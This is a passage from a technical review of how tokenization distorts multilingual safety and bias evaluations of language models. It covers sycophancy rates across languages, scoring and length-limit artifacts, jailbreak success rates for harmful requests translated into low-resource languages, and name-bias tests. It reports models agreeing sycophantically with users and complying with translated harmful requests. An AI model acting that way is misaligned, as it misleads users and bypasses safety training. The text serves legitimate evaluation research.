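S(x, y) = (1/N) Σ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

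An item counts as sycophantic if the agreeing reply has the higher average. The sycophancy rate is the share of such items.

The study divides the languages into 19 high-resource, 14 low-resource and five "zero-shot" languages. The zero-shot languages (Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia) are nearly absent from the usual instruction-tuning data. The table shows the sycophancy rates.

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
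|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The topic made little difference to the gap between languages. Mistral's sycophancy rate was 28.8 points higher in zero-shot languages than in high-resource ones on safety-critical topics, such as illegal activities, and 29.0 points higher on neutral topics. Shah and colleagues conclude that safety training gives users of neglected languages no extra protection on the topics where it matters most.

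### The evidence that fertility is the cause

Shah and colleagues suggest that when a tokenizer cuts words into many pieces, the model represents their meaning less well, and the refusals it learned in training fail to trigger. They tested this with a rank correlation between each language's fertility and its sycophancy rate. They describe the correlation as strong for general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, and charts in the appendix show it, but they give no coefficient in the text or tables.

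The paper reports a regression that predicts a language's sycophancy rate from its resource tier, language family and script. Adding family and script to the tier raised the share of variation explained from 32–72%, depending on the model, to 61–91%. The regression does not include fertility. The improvement is also less impressive than it looks, because the 38 languages have 10 families and 18 scripts, and 13 of the scripts belong to only one language in the sample. If each script is a separate category, the regression can fit those 13 languages perfectly whatever their rates are.

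The team also measured fertility as tokens per space-separated word. Khmer, Lao and Burmese, three of the five zero-shot languages, do not put spaces between words, so a whole phrase can count as one word and inflate their fertility values. *Beyond Fertility* (2025) partly attributes the very high fertility of Chinese to its lack of word boundaries. Chinese, Japanese and Thai have inflated values too, but they are in the high-resource tier, so the error could strengthen or weaken the correlation.

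Even a strong correlation would not establish the cause, because languages with high fertility also tend to have little training text, as they did in *The Token Tax*. Translation quality may also vary with resource tier. Shah and colleagues used three translation systems, and the nine languages translated with one of them, TowerInstruct, are all high-resource.

### How the token count can change the winner

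Suppose an agreeing reply A has a total log-probability of −12 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and a non-agreeing reply B has −15. The model assigns A about 20 times the probability of B, since e³ ≈ 20. If A has 6 tokens and B has 10, their averages per token are −2.0 and −1.5, so B scores higher and the item does not count as sycophantic. If the tokenizer instead splits A into 12 tokens and the total stays the same, A's average is −1.0, so A scores higher and the item counts as sycophantic, although neither reply's probability has changed.

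Let a and b be the sizes of the two totals, here 12 and 15, and let N_A and N_B be the token counts. A wins when

N_A / N_B > a / b

In the example, a/b is 0.8. The ratio of token counts is 0.6 in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

Under this rule, high fertility in a language favours agreement only if the tokenizer splits the agreeing replies more finely than the others. If it doubles the token count of both replies, the ratio and the winner stay the same.

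That could easily happen on individual items, because the replies differ in length and vocabulary. In the three English examples in the appendix, the agreeing reply has 22, 18 and 29 words and the other has 20, 25 and 30. Translation and the tokenizer can both change these ratios. Shah and colleagues do not report reply lengths in tokens for any language, so it is unknown whether the changes favour agreement on average. The objection is based on the formula and has not been shown to explain their results.

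*Apples to Apples?* (2026) provides direct evidence that averages per token distort comparisons between languages. It used 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages with one of five vocabulary sizes. The training texts were translations of one another. The more tokens a tokenizer needed for the test text, the lower the model's average loss per token (rank correlation −0.93). Of four languages, the multilingual model BLOOM did best on Russian by this measure, although its training data contained little Russian. Its tokenizer cuts unfamiliar text into small pieces, which lowers the loss per token.

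### Total, per character or per byte

The simplest alternative is to compare the totals without dividing them. *Apples to Apples?* recommends this for comparing languages on translations of the same text, and found no significant correlation between the totals and the number of tokens, characters or bytes. But a sycophancy test compares two different replies in the same language. Each additional token can only lower a total, so totals favour the shorter reply, as *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) points out.

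Dividing by the number of characters or bytes corrects for length without using the tokenizer. The table applies three scores to the example above, assuming that A has 60 characters and B has 100.

| Score | A in 6 tokens | A in 12 tokens | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −12 | −12 | −15 |
| Per token | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Per character | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.15 |

A always ranks above B by total score and below it by score per character. Only the ranking by score per token changes with the tokenizer. *Beyond Metrics* (2024) notes the same problem for comparisons between models.

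A verdict can be stable and still be wrong. Averaging a reply's score over its length, in any unit, favors replies with long, predictable phrases, because these add length while barely changing the total score. Gu and colleagues chose the score per character for five of the benchmarks in their standard, including MMLU, but found that it slightly improved some models' results on a set of yes-or-no questions only because "yes" is one letter longer than "no".

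Scoring per character or per byte also distorts comparisons between languages. Chinese needs few characters to express a meaning, so it scores badly per character. Khmer letters, like Devanagari ones, typically take three bytes, so the same total loss looks better per byte in Khmer than in English. In the models that *Apples to Apples?* tested, loss per byte had an almost perfect negative correlation with the number of bytes (−0.94). These distortions matter less in a choice between two replies in the same script, because they affect both almost equally.

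Totals also depend partly on tokenization. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) argues that cutting a text into more tokens lowers its total regardless of what the model knows. The Llama 3.2 tokenizer uses 1.24 tokens per word in English and 1.60 to 1.71 in Portuguese, French and Spanish. However, more tokens do not necessarily lower the total. Once the model has seen the first piece of a word, it can predict the rest almost with certainty, so the later pieces barely lower the total. The total falls only if the model has learned to predict the pieces less well than the whole word.

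That does seem to happen. Meister found that higher fertility goes with slightly more bits per byte in languages the model was trained on. For languages outside the training data, tokenizers with narrower vocabularies gave better scores, apparently because the model handles single bytes better than long, rare tokens. Scores in a language like Lao may therefore partly reflect how a model handles bytes.

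For sycophancy, it may be better to measure how much the user's opinion changes the probability of each reply. *Lessons from the Trenches* describes a score of this kind based on mutual information:

M(y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y | x₀)

Here x is the prompt with the user's opinion, and x₀ could be a neutral question on the same topic. The reply has the same tokens in both terms, so the effects of its length and awkward wording largely cancel out. Suppose adding the user's opinion raises the agreeing reply's total from −14 to −12 and leaves the other reply's total at −15. Then M is 2 for the agreeing reply and 0 for the other, so the opinion has moved the model towards agreement.

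### Losing the ability to choose

Even with a perfect correction for length, poor understanding could still look like sycophancy in this test. A model that cannot understand the prompt or tell the replies apart will choose the agreeing reply about half the time, provided nothing else about the replies favours one side. In high-resource languages, the models chose it in 20.5% to 37.3% of cases, so a loss of understanding would raise the sycophancy rate towards 50% even if the model had no greater tendency to agree.

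Suppose a model behaves as it does in high-resource languages on most items and chooses at random on a share s of them. If its high-resource rate is r, the new rate is

(1 − s) · r + s · 50%

If random choice alone explained Llama's rise from 24.1% to 35.2%, the model would have to be choosing at random on 43% of the items. The same explanation would require random choices on 55% of the items for Gemma and 80% for Qwen. Random choice alone cannot explain the zero-shot rates of Aya, Mistral and Sarvam-M, which exceed 50%. On safety-critical topics, some models exceeded 70% in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

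Rates that high need another explanation. The models may really favour agreement in these languages, or they may favour replies that repeat the prompt. In the English examples, the agreeing replies reuse more of the user's own words, such as "strict authoritarian governments" and "messy democracies". Even a model that is weak in Khmer may find strings easy to predict when they have already appeared in the prompt. The agreeing reply would then score higher for a reason unrelated to the opinion it expresses, whether the software used totals or averages. A test with replies that repeat the prompt equally could check this hypothesis.

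These explanations also fit the similar rises on dangerous and harmless topics, since poor understanding of Lao should affect questions about diets as much as questions about tax evasion.

### The case for the test, and two exceptions

Shah and colleagues were right to use fixed replies. In languages a model barely knows, it often writes ungrammatical or irrelevant text, and a judge cannot reliably tell agreement from confusion. Comparing two finished replies avoids this problem in the output. But the model still has to understand the prompt and both replies, and confusion at that point pushes the rate towards 50%, so the team overstates its case in saying that the score completely isolates safety alignment from fluency.

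Shah and colleagues regard the results for Sarvam-M and Gemma 3 as evidence that fertility plays a causal role in sycophancy. Neither model was much more sycophantic in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Ten of the 14 low-resource languages are Indian or widely spoken in India, and according to the paper, both models have tokenizers designed to handle Indian scripts efficiently. Fertility and the sycophancy rate are both higher in zero-shot languages such as Khmer and Lao.

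But the models also had more training in the languages where they do well, so the comparison does not isolate the tokenizer. Elsewhere in the paper, Shah and colleagues name training data coverage as the decisive factor. The results weaken the claim that low-resource languages always produce high rates in this test, and are compatible with a model choosing more reliably in languages it has learned well.

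The appendix makes the causal claim harder to accept. If Sarvam-M and Gemma did well where fertility is low and failed where it is high, their fertility and sycophancy should be clearly correlated. Instead, a caption reports a "dissociation" between fertility and sycophancy in these models and attributes it to their special vocabularies.

Two of the zero-shot languages, Assamese and Odia, are Indian languages and could help separate the explanations. Assamese shares its script with Bengali, which is in the low-resource tier, so a tokenizer that handles Bengali well should also handle Assamese fairly well. If Sarvam-M's rate for Assamese is close to its rate for Bengali, that would support the tokenizer explanation. If it is close to the rate for Khmer, lack of training is the more likely cause. The published table combines all five zero-shot languages, so it does not show which explanation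 is right.

### A reanalysis that could decide

Shah and colleagues have released their code and data, and the models are open, so other researchers can rescore the same replies, perhaps starting with total scores and averages per character. If Mistral's rise from 28.0% to 57.2% largely disappeared under both scores, the token count would be the likely cause. If the rise remained under both, dividing by tokens could not explain it.

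The rescoring should also report the difference between the two replies' scores. A model that has lost the ability to choose will have many differences close to zero, spread evenly on both sides, while one that prefers agreement will score the agreeing reply clearly higher.

An even better test would keep both replies but reverse the user's opinion in the prompt, so that the reply that used to agree now disagrees. A sycophantic model should then switch to the other reply, while a model that scores one reply higher only because its wording is easier to predict should stay with it.

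Fertility should be measured per character or on translations of the same text, instead of per space-separated word, and compared with sycophancy among languages with similar amounts of training data. The comparison should also account for the content of the prompts. In *Extending Beacon to Hindi*, Sattigeri (2026) gave four models 50 forced-choice prompts in English, in literal Hindi translation and in culturally adapted Hindi, and attributes the difference in sycophancy between languages to the adaptation. The two Hindi versions share a script, so a difference in sycophancy between them is unlikely to come mainly from fertility.

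### Limits on the length of a reply

Unlike a test with fixed replies, a refusal test usually depends on how much the model may write, because it lets the model write its own reply and cuts that reply off after a set number of tokens. *Minionese*, for example, used a limit of 512 tokens in every language, which allows about 394 words at 1.3 tokens per word but only 85 at 6. The number of tokens per word also varies within Europe. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) measured about 2.2 for Ukrainian with Llama 4 Maverick, so the same limit would allow about 233 words.

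In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that when attacks are scored by checking for refusal phrases, the number of generated tokens can change the measured success rate by up to 30%. They therefore fixed the generation limit at 512 tokens and trained a classifier that is less sensitive to length.

The direction of the effect depends on the judge. HarmBench always takes the model's most probable next token, so a higher token limit can extend a reply but not change its earlier text. The added text can contain a refusal phrase but cannot remove one, so under phrase matching a higher limit can lower the success rate but not raise it. A tight limit may therefore hide a late refusal and make a language with high fertility look less safe. With StrongREJECT, a tight limit would tend to make such a language look safer, because a reply cut off early is less specific. HarmBench's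 own classifier should be less affected, since it also counts a clear but unsuccessful attempt to comply.

The choice of judge can greatly change the score for the same replies, as it did for Yong and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into the same four low-resource languages and sent them to three open models. Counting only the best of the four replies to each request, phrase matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a judge using StrongREJECT's criteria gave 2.7%. For one model, 31 of the 50 selected replies only translated the request back into English. The study did not vary the length limit, so it does not show how much truncation adds to such differences.

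The limit still has no common standard. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, report that some studies fix the number of tokens the model writes, while others fix the number the judge reads. They recommend letting the model finish and judging the full reply, because this is closest to normal use. Judging full replies would also remove the advantage of languages with low fertility, though it would cost more.

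The best recent evidence that a limit on output tokens can distort comparisons between languages comes from *Mind the Cap* (Goyal and Ray, 2026), which tested two 8-billion-parameter models on school mathematics problems in German, Thai and Swahili. It compared working in the original language with strategies that use translation, and varied that limit. The measured gap between the two approaches changed by up to 57 points. Where the limit cut off many answers, correcting for length moved the gap by up to 38.9 points and could reverse which approach scored higher.

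Goyal and Ray also added Thai entries to the vocabulary, which lets a model say the same thing in fewer tokens. This narrowed the gap by 4.9 points at a limit that still cut off 19% of the answers, but did not narrow it at the limit they had chosen in advance for their main test. The larger vocabulary therefore seems to have helped by leaving more room to answer, not by improving the model's mathematics.

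A limit can also affect answers it does not cut off. When Goyal and Ray kept the real limit constant but told the model it had 128 tokens instead of 2,048, accuracy in Thai changed by 5.1 points. Safety tests that mention a limit in the prompt could have a similar problem, since a model may shorten its answer more in a language that needs many tokens.

If letting every reply finish is too expensive, evaluators can adjust the limit to the language. A language that takes 6 tokens per word would need a limit of about 2,360 tokens, instead of 512, to fit 394 words. Evaluators should also report the share of replies cut off in each language, because a model may write longer answers in one language than in another even when both limits allow the same number of words.

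## Names in bias tests

Token counts also vary between names in the same language. Many tests of social bias give a model the same text twice and change only a person's name. If the model treats the two people differently, researchers usually attribute this to the race or gender that the names suggest. But a tokenizer may keep one name whole and split the other, so tokenization could also cause some of the difference.

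### The standard design

The design comes from research on human employers. For a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, some with names typical of White Americans and others with names typical of Black Americans. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. The same paper ran a similar test on 14 language models and found that the direction of the bias had reversed between model generations.

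Differences between groups can be very small in current models. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five models job applications, credit files and emergency cases that differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In the ranking task, being listed first mattered at least as much as any demographic difference they measured. An unrelated difference between the names could easily produce or hide a group difference this small.

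*Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) illustrates the problem with the names Emily and Emilee. They suggest similar people, but a tokenizer may encode Emily as one token and Emilee as two tokens, Emi·lee. The model then has a learned embedding for Emily, but for Emilee it must combine two embeddings that it also uses in other words.

Changing a name in a test also changes the spelling, which can affect the result by itself. Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, tested a version of ColBERTv2, a model that scores how well documents match a search query. Swapping one name for another changed a document's score by an average of 11.4%, and swapping in an invented string changed it by 13.7%. Each average comes from only five pairs of strings, so the difference between them means little. But invented strings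 can evidently change scores a lot too, so a large change does not prove that the model responded to race or gender.

### Separating token count from race and gender

An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, collected 5,748 first names from U.S. voter files. They assigned each name to the racial or ethnic group of more than half its bearers and took its gender from baby-name records. The tokenizer of BERT, an early language model, kept White names and male names as single tokens much more often than other names. Earlier research had found that White male names are also the most frequent in pretraining text.

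Comparing Black and White names often also means comparing names with different token counts. To separate the effects of race and token count, An and Rudinger sorted 686 names into 24 cells by race or ethnicity (four groups), gender (two) and token count (one, two or three), with up to 30 names per cell. Comparing one-token Black female names with one-token White female names shows the effect of race with gender and token count held constant. Comparing one-token with three-token Black female names shows the effect of token count.

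The researchers inserted the names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations and generated millions of wrong answers. For each name, they measured how often wrong answers containing a particular word misled the model. With "Nichelle", for example, 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent" misled it, or about 3.4%. They repeated this for 736 words, which gave each name a profile of rates, one per word.

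To compare two cells, the researchers averaged three random profiles from each and assigned every name to the cell with the nearer average. If the model treated both cells alike, about 50% of the assignments would be correct. For BERT, accuracy was close to 100% in almost every comparison, whether the cells differed in race, gender or token count, though one exception was single-token Asian male and female names, which were indistinguishable. The results were weaker for RoBERTa and GPT-2, which use a different kind of tokenizer. Both split Nancy into N·ancy, whereas BERT keeps it whole.

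Race, gender and token count each make a difference when the other two are held constant. The accuracy shows that the profiles differ consistently, but not how large the difference is or which group fares worse. These comparisons also do not control for how often a name occurs in text. Single-token names are more frequent on average, so part of the apparent effect of token count may come from the model having seen those names more often.

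### Which names get a single token

Nayeem and Rafiei checked 497,583 first names, mainly from Florida's voter register, against 12 tokenizers of newer models. Some tokenizers treat names identically, so there are effectively eight different ones. Only 23,095 names are single tokens in at least one tokenizer, and only 4,052 are single tokens in all 12.

Even these counts are high for ordinary text, because they include a name if any of eight variants with different capitals and spaces is a single token. GPT-5's tokenizer has 13,575 single-token names by this rule, but only 6,769 in the form a name usually takes within a sentence, with a capital first letter and a space before it.

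The demographic comparison uses 7,469 fairly common names with clear associations. At least one tokenizer keeps 49.8% of the male-associated names whole, but 25.7% of the female-associated ones. The figures are 47.2% for White names, 46.4% for Asian and Pacific Islander names and 17.6% for Black names. When race and gender are combined, they range from 12.1% for Black female names to 64.8% for White male names.

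Nayeem and Rafiei fitted a regression that predicts a name's odds of being a single token, accounting for the name's frequency and length. If p is the probability that a name is a single token, the odds are p/(1 − p), and an odds ratio of 2 means the odds are twice as high.

| Characteristic of the name | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| More frequent by one standard deviation | 2.94 |
| Longer by one standard deviation | 0.51 |
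| Male rather than female | 3.36 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander rather than White | 1.55 |
| Hispanic rather than White | 0.47 |
| Black rather than White | 0.42 |

The percentages above give unadjusted odds ratios of about 0.24 for Black names and 2.9 for male names. Frequency and length thus explain part of the racial gap but apparently none of the gender gap.

However, "frequency" here is the number of people with the name in the register, while a tokenizer's vocabulary depends on how often a string occurs in text. If men appear on web pages more often than women, male names will have their own tokens more often than their number of bearers predicts. Some names, such as Mark and Will, are also ordinary words. The remaining gaps show that names with equally many bearers are often tokenized differently, but they do not show that tokenizers favour any group beyond what text frequency would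 produce.

### What 200 matched pairs show inside the model

Nayeem and Rafiei next asked whether a model represents people differently depending on whether their name is a single token. They paired names that are single tokens in Qwen, Llama and Ministral with names that all three models split into two or three tokens. Both names in a pair belong to the same one of eight groups by race and gender. Within each group, they chose the 25 pairs with the lowest mismatch score:

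D = |Δ log n| + 0.25 |Δℓ| + 1.5 |Δr| + 1.5 |Δg| + 0.25 f

Each Δ is the difference between the two names' values. For each name, n is its frequency, ℓ is its number of letters, and r and g are the shares of its bearers who belong to its main racial group and gender. The term f is 1 if the first letters differ and 0 otherwise. For example, two invented names might have 400 and 300 bearers, five and six letters, racial shares of 90% and 86%, gender shares of 99% and 97%, and the same first letter. With natural logarithms, D = 0.29 + 0.25 + 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.63.

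The prompts describe an applicant or patient and end with a phrase such as "In one adjective, Emily seems". The researchers took the model's activation at that point in an intermediate layer and converted it into probabilities for a list of adjectives. Their measure of "concept accessibility" is a weighted sum of these probabilities:

S = Σ wₐ P(a), over all adjectives a in the list

For a fellowship application, "excellent" has a weight of 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. For a medical case, where a high score means greater concern, "worried" has a weight of 4.06 and "healthy" −2.88. The gap for a pair is the single-token name's score minus the split name's score. Moving 1.6 percentage points of probability from "lacking" to "excellent" would raise the fellowship score by 0.13.

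Half of the pairs were used to choose the adjectives and the layer for each model, and the results come from the other half. The last column of the table gives the same measure for the final output, averaged over the three models.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-3B | Average | Average at output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship (promise) | 0.366 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.131 | −0.027 |
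| Hiring (competence) | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.072 | −0.100 |
| Medical case (concern) | 0.170 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.059 | −0.213 |
| Loan (trustworthiness) | 0.154 | 0.002 | −0.003 | 0.051 | 0.081 |

All four overall averages are positive, as are the averages for each of the eight demographic groups. But Qwen accounts for more than 90% of every overall average, while the gaps are small in Llama and close to zero in Ministral. The direction of the gap is more consistent than its size, at least for hiring, where the gap is positive in all 24 combinations of model and demographic group. For loans, it is positive in only 15 of the 24.

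The output results weaken the link to behaviour. In the layers that Nayeem and Rafiei selected, single-token names are associated with more favourable words about job applicants, but the relationship reverses at the output. In their wider test of eight models, seven also had a clearly negative gap at the output for hiring, meaning that the adjectives they were about to generate were less favourable for single-token names. A bias test based only on a model's answers could therefore find the opposite of what the intermediate layer suggests.

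The average gap in the first half of the pairs had a correlation of 0.992 with the average gap in the second half, across models, tasks and strengths of evidence, so the gaps do not come from a few odd names. But gaps caused by any other property that consistently distinguishes single-token names from split ones would also match across the two halves.

### What the interventions add

In a further experiment, Nayeem and Rafiei tested whether the internal differences they measured could affect a decision. For each model, they calculated a direction in the activations that separates favourable from unfavourable adjectives. They then asked the model to choose between two candidates with identical files. They added the direction to the activations at the single-token name and subtracted it at the split name, then reversed the signs in a second run.

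The probability of choosing the single-token name differed between the two runs by 0.153 for Qwen, 0.155 for Llama and 0.094 for Ministral. The choice shifted as expected for all 200 pairs in Qwen and Llama and for 195 in Ministral. Random and unrelated directions had less effect in Qwen and Llama. In Ministral, the chosen direction clearly outperformed them only when the researchers intervened two layers earlier.

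This shows that a model can use this kind of information at a name when it makes a choice, but not that the token split normally changes the choice, because the researchers changed the activations and not the tokens. They also chose how large to make the changes, so the resulting shifts do not indicate how much the much smaller natural differences matter.

### Why token count may not be the cause

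Nayeem and Rafiei could not observe how often each model had seen each name in training, so they do not present tokenization as an isolated cause. This limitation is serious because if two names are equally common in Florida but only one is a single token, that one probably appears more often on the web. The model will then usually have learned more about it, regardless of how it is tokenized. Splitting the same name into different tokens would hold this exposure constant, but the new token sequence would be unfamiliar to the model.

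*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) found no sign that token count matters. It analysed 300,000 responses from small open models that had to choose which of two names fitted a sentence better. The models tended to choose female, older, more popular and White names, but the names they chose most often had about as many tokens as the rest. This is weak evidence against an effect, because Bhetwal and colleagues did not match the names on other properties and left token count out of their regression. All the names also came from lists of the 500 most popular, so the range of token counts was probably narrow.

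### When to match names on token count

Suppose that a résumé screener recommends 60% of applicants with single-token names and 50% of those with split names, regardless of their group. (The numbers in this example and the next are invented.) In group A, 60% of people have single-token names, compared with 10% in group B. The screener then recommends these shares of real applicants:

A: 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 50% = 56%

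B: 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 50% = 51%

A test that compares only names with the same token count finds no gap, because at each count both groups are recommended at the same rate, either 60% or 50%. Overall, though, applicants from group B are recommended five percentage points less often. Group affects how a name is split into tokens, and the split affects how the applicant is treated. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, calls controlling for such an intermediate step over-control bias if the aim is to measure the whole effect.

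Now suppose that half of the people in each group have single-token names. The same screener recommends 55% of real applicants from both groups, so there is no gap. But a researcher happens to choose ten names for each group, of which nine are single tokens in group A and two in group B:

A: 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 50% = 59%

B: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 50% = 52%

The researcher wrongly attributes the test's seven-point gap to the groups. Matching the names on token count would remove the gap.

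In both examples, the gap is the difference in the share of single-token names multiplied by the ten-point advantage of having one. The researcher cannot tell which case applies from the test results alone, without knowing how common single-token names are among the people the test is meant to represent.

An accidental difference is most likely when a test uses few names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) points out that a test with one name per group cannot separate the effect of that name from the effect of the group. Adding names reduces this problem but does not remove a difference shared across the group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) found that three largely different lists of names changed models' answers in almost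 the same way, with correlations of about 0.99. This suggests that the choice of individual names matters little, but if Black names tend to have more tokens in all three lists, any effect of token count would appear in all three. Answers to Black and White names also correlated at about 0.99, so a correlation this high reveals little about small differences between groups.

### Is the token split an acceptable reason?

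Controlling for an intermediate step on a causal path can be legitimate. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) discusses admissions at Berkeley, where the overall admission rate was lower for women than for men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjustment for department their rate was slightly higher than men's. The paper calls department choice a resolving variable if one accepts its influence as non-discriminatory.

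The same argument is hard to make for tokens. Applicants do not choose whether a tokenizer splits their names, and the split has nothing to do with their qualifications. An and Rudinger likewise note that the harm would remain even if tokenization were the main cause of unequal treatment, although the finding might point to a technical solution. A developer looking for that solution has good reason to compare names with equal token counts, because the comparison shows how much unfairness a better tokenizer could not remove.

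Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues more generally that what to hold constant is a substantive choice that sound statistics doesn't dictate. In a reanalysis of an experiment with political candidates, Hispanic voters showed no preference for Hispanic candidates when all other traits were equal, but they did when the candidates' other traits varied with ethnicity as they do in society. Both results are valid because they answer different questions.

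Matching names by token count can also make them less typical. If only 12.1% of Black female names are single tokens in any tokenizer, a test restricted to single-token names excludes most of them. Those that remain may be unusually frequent in text or also be ordinary words. The test would then compare fairly typical White names with unusual Black names, and any difference in results could come from what makes those Black names unusual.

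Nayeem and Rafiei recommend checking every name with the tokenizer of the model under test, then balancing the names by token count, reporting results separately for each count, or testing how much the conclusion depends on the count. Each model needs its own check because tokenizers can split the same name differently, as they do with Nancy. But balancing alone would miss the unfairness in the first example. A better report would give both the gap for names as they occur in each group and the gap between names with equal token counts.

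The first figure should weight each name by the number of people who have it. The percentages from Nayeem and Rafiei count each name once, and since common names are more often single tokens, they probably understate the share of people with single-token names. Researchers can calculate this figure without access to the tokenizer, including for hosted models whose tokenizers are not public.

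## Test designs that separate tokenization from everything else

Names matched on token count can still differ in other ways, such as how often they occur in text. Researchers can remove more of these differences by training models that differ only in their tokenizer, or by giving one model the same text split into different tokens. Weaker designs are still useful when neither is possible, for example with a hosted model whose tokenizer is secret.

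### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, trained 14 language models that were as similar as possible apart from their tokenizers. The tokenizers come from existing models such as GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. Their vocabularies range from 259 entries, for ByT5's tokenizer, which works on single bytes, to more than 250,000.

Every model has the same architecture, with about one billion parameters outside the embeddings. Each was trained on 40 billion tokens of English and 15 billion each of Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. The team combined the 14 vocabularies into one list, so that a token found in several vocabularies starts with the same random embedding in every model that uses it.

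The models still differ in two other ways. All used the same number of training tokens, so those with more efficient tokenizers were trained on more text, about 471 gigabytes with Gemma 2's tokenizer and 100 with ByT5's. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained four further models on equal amounts of text. The amount of text affected accuracy on ordinary questions but did not explain how well the models handled altered ones. A larger vocabulary also needs a larger embedding table, so the models' total size ranges from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026, *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*).

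The main test starts from 40 easy questions, such as completing "The capital of France is", which almost all the models answer correctly. Native speakers translated them and wrote altered versions of the kind that real users produce. Examples include Turkish typed on an English keyboard, which turns "ş" into "s", and Chinese written in Latin letters. Smaller sets cover arithmetic and science. With A as accuracy on the original questions and A′ as accuracy on the altered ones, the score is the relative drop:

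drop = (A − A′) / A

A fall from 80% to 60% is a relative drop of 0.25. The alterations change the text as well as the tokens, so one model's drop does not isolate the effect of tokenization. But all 14 models answer the same altered questions, so differences between their drops must come from the tokenizer, its side effects on model size and training text, or chance. The table shows six of the 14 models.

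| Tokenizer | Noise, non-English | Styled characters | Average of all categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| ByT5 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| XGLM | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Tekken | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

TokenMonster did best, although its vocabulary has only 32,000 entries and comes from English text alone. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that the tokenizer helps the model by splitting a word in much the same way regardless of capitalization and spacing. But the TokenMonster model was also less accurate on the original questions, which makes its score look better. On four-option questions, falling to chance is a relative drop of 0.72 for a model that starts at 90% accuracy, but 0.64 for one that starts at 70%.

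XGLM's result for styled characters comes from its tokenizer, which first normalizes the text by turning decorative letters into plain ones, so the model never receives the alteration. For the same reason, the model cannot read or write such letters when the styling matters.

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design affects robustness more than model size does. With Llama's tokenizer, the average drop was 0.26 for models with 300 million and one billion parameters and 0.22 for one with seven billion. But 13 of the 14 tokenizers had average drops between 0.22 and 0.27, so using the largest model reduced the drop by about as much as the full range across those 13. The team trained only one model per tokenizer in the main set. Its error estimates come from resampling the test results, so they do not show how much results would vary between training runs.

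### Which property of the tokenizer matters

Existing tokenizers differ in many ways at once, so comparing these 14 models cannot isolate which property is responsible. Meister therefore trained 44 new tokenizers, each with about 128,000 entries, that vary in their algorithm, their rules for splitting text before any merges, and their training text. Meister then trained models of 1.27 billion parameters with these and two existing tokenizers. Keeping the vocabulary size constant removes most of the difference in model size.

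The strongest predictor was Rényi efficiency, which measures how evenly a text uses the vocabulary's entries. Its rank correlation with bits per byte was −0.80 in the languages the models had trained on, so models whose tokenizers used the vocabulary more evenly tended to predict text better. Other correlations were misleading. For example, models whose tokenizers split variable names in code more often tended to predict ordinary text worse (0.53), which makes little sense as a direct effect. This correlation disappeared among the 19 tokenizers built with plain BPE (−0.03), so the measure had apparently just distinguished BPE from other algorithms.

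In a broader analysis in October 2026, Lopardo and colleagues compared 29 measures of tokenizers with results on 48 benchmarks. They used 159 models: the 14 from *TokSuite*, 45 English models from an earlier study and 100 of their own in five languages.

Tokenizers clearly affected the results. Among the 14 *TokSuite* models, average performance differed by 4.5 percentage points, and on one benchmark the scores ranged from 36% to 82%. But none of the 29 measures reliably predicted which tokenizer would do better. Nineteen had a statistically significant correlation with performance, but the strongest correlation was only 0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. No pair of measures accounted for more than 9%.

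One new measure correlated at −0.85 with English performance in the *TokSuite* models but had no consistent relationship with performance in the team's own models. Lopardo and colleagues warn that a study of one measure in one family of models will often find a significant correlation that does not hold elsewhere. Each of Meister's correlations comes from a single family, which is a reason for caution about them.

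The result is also a reason for caution about fertility, which was one of the measures. But it does not rule out an effect of fertility on safety across languages, because Lopardo and colleagues compared models within each language, whereas the studies of refusal and sycophancy tested the same model in different languages.

### What a refusal study would need

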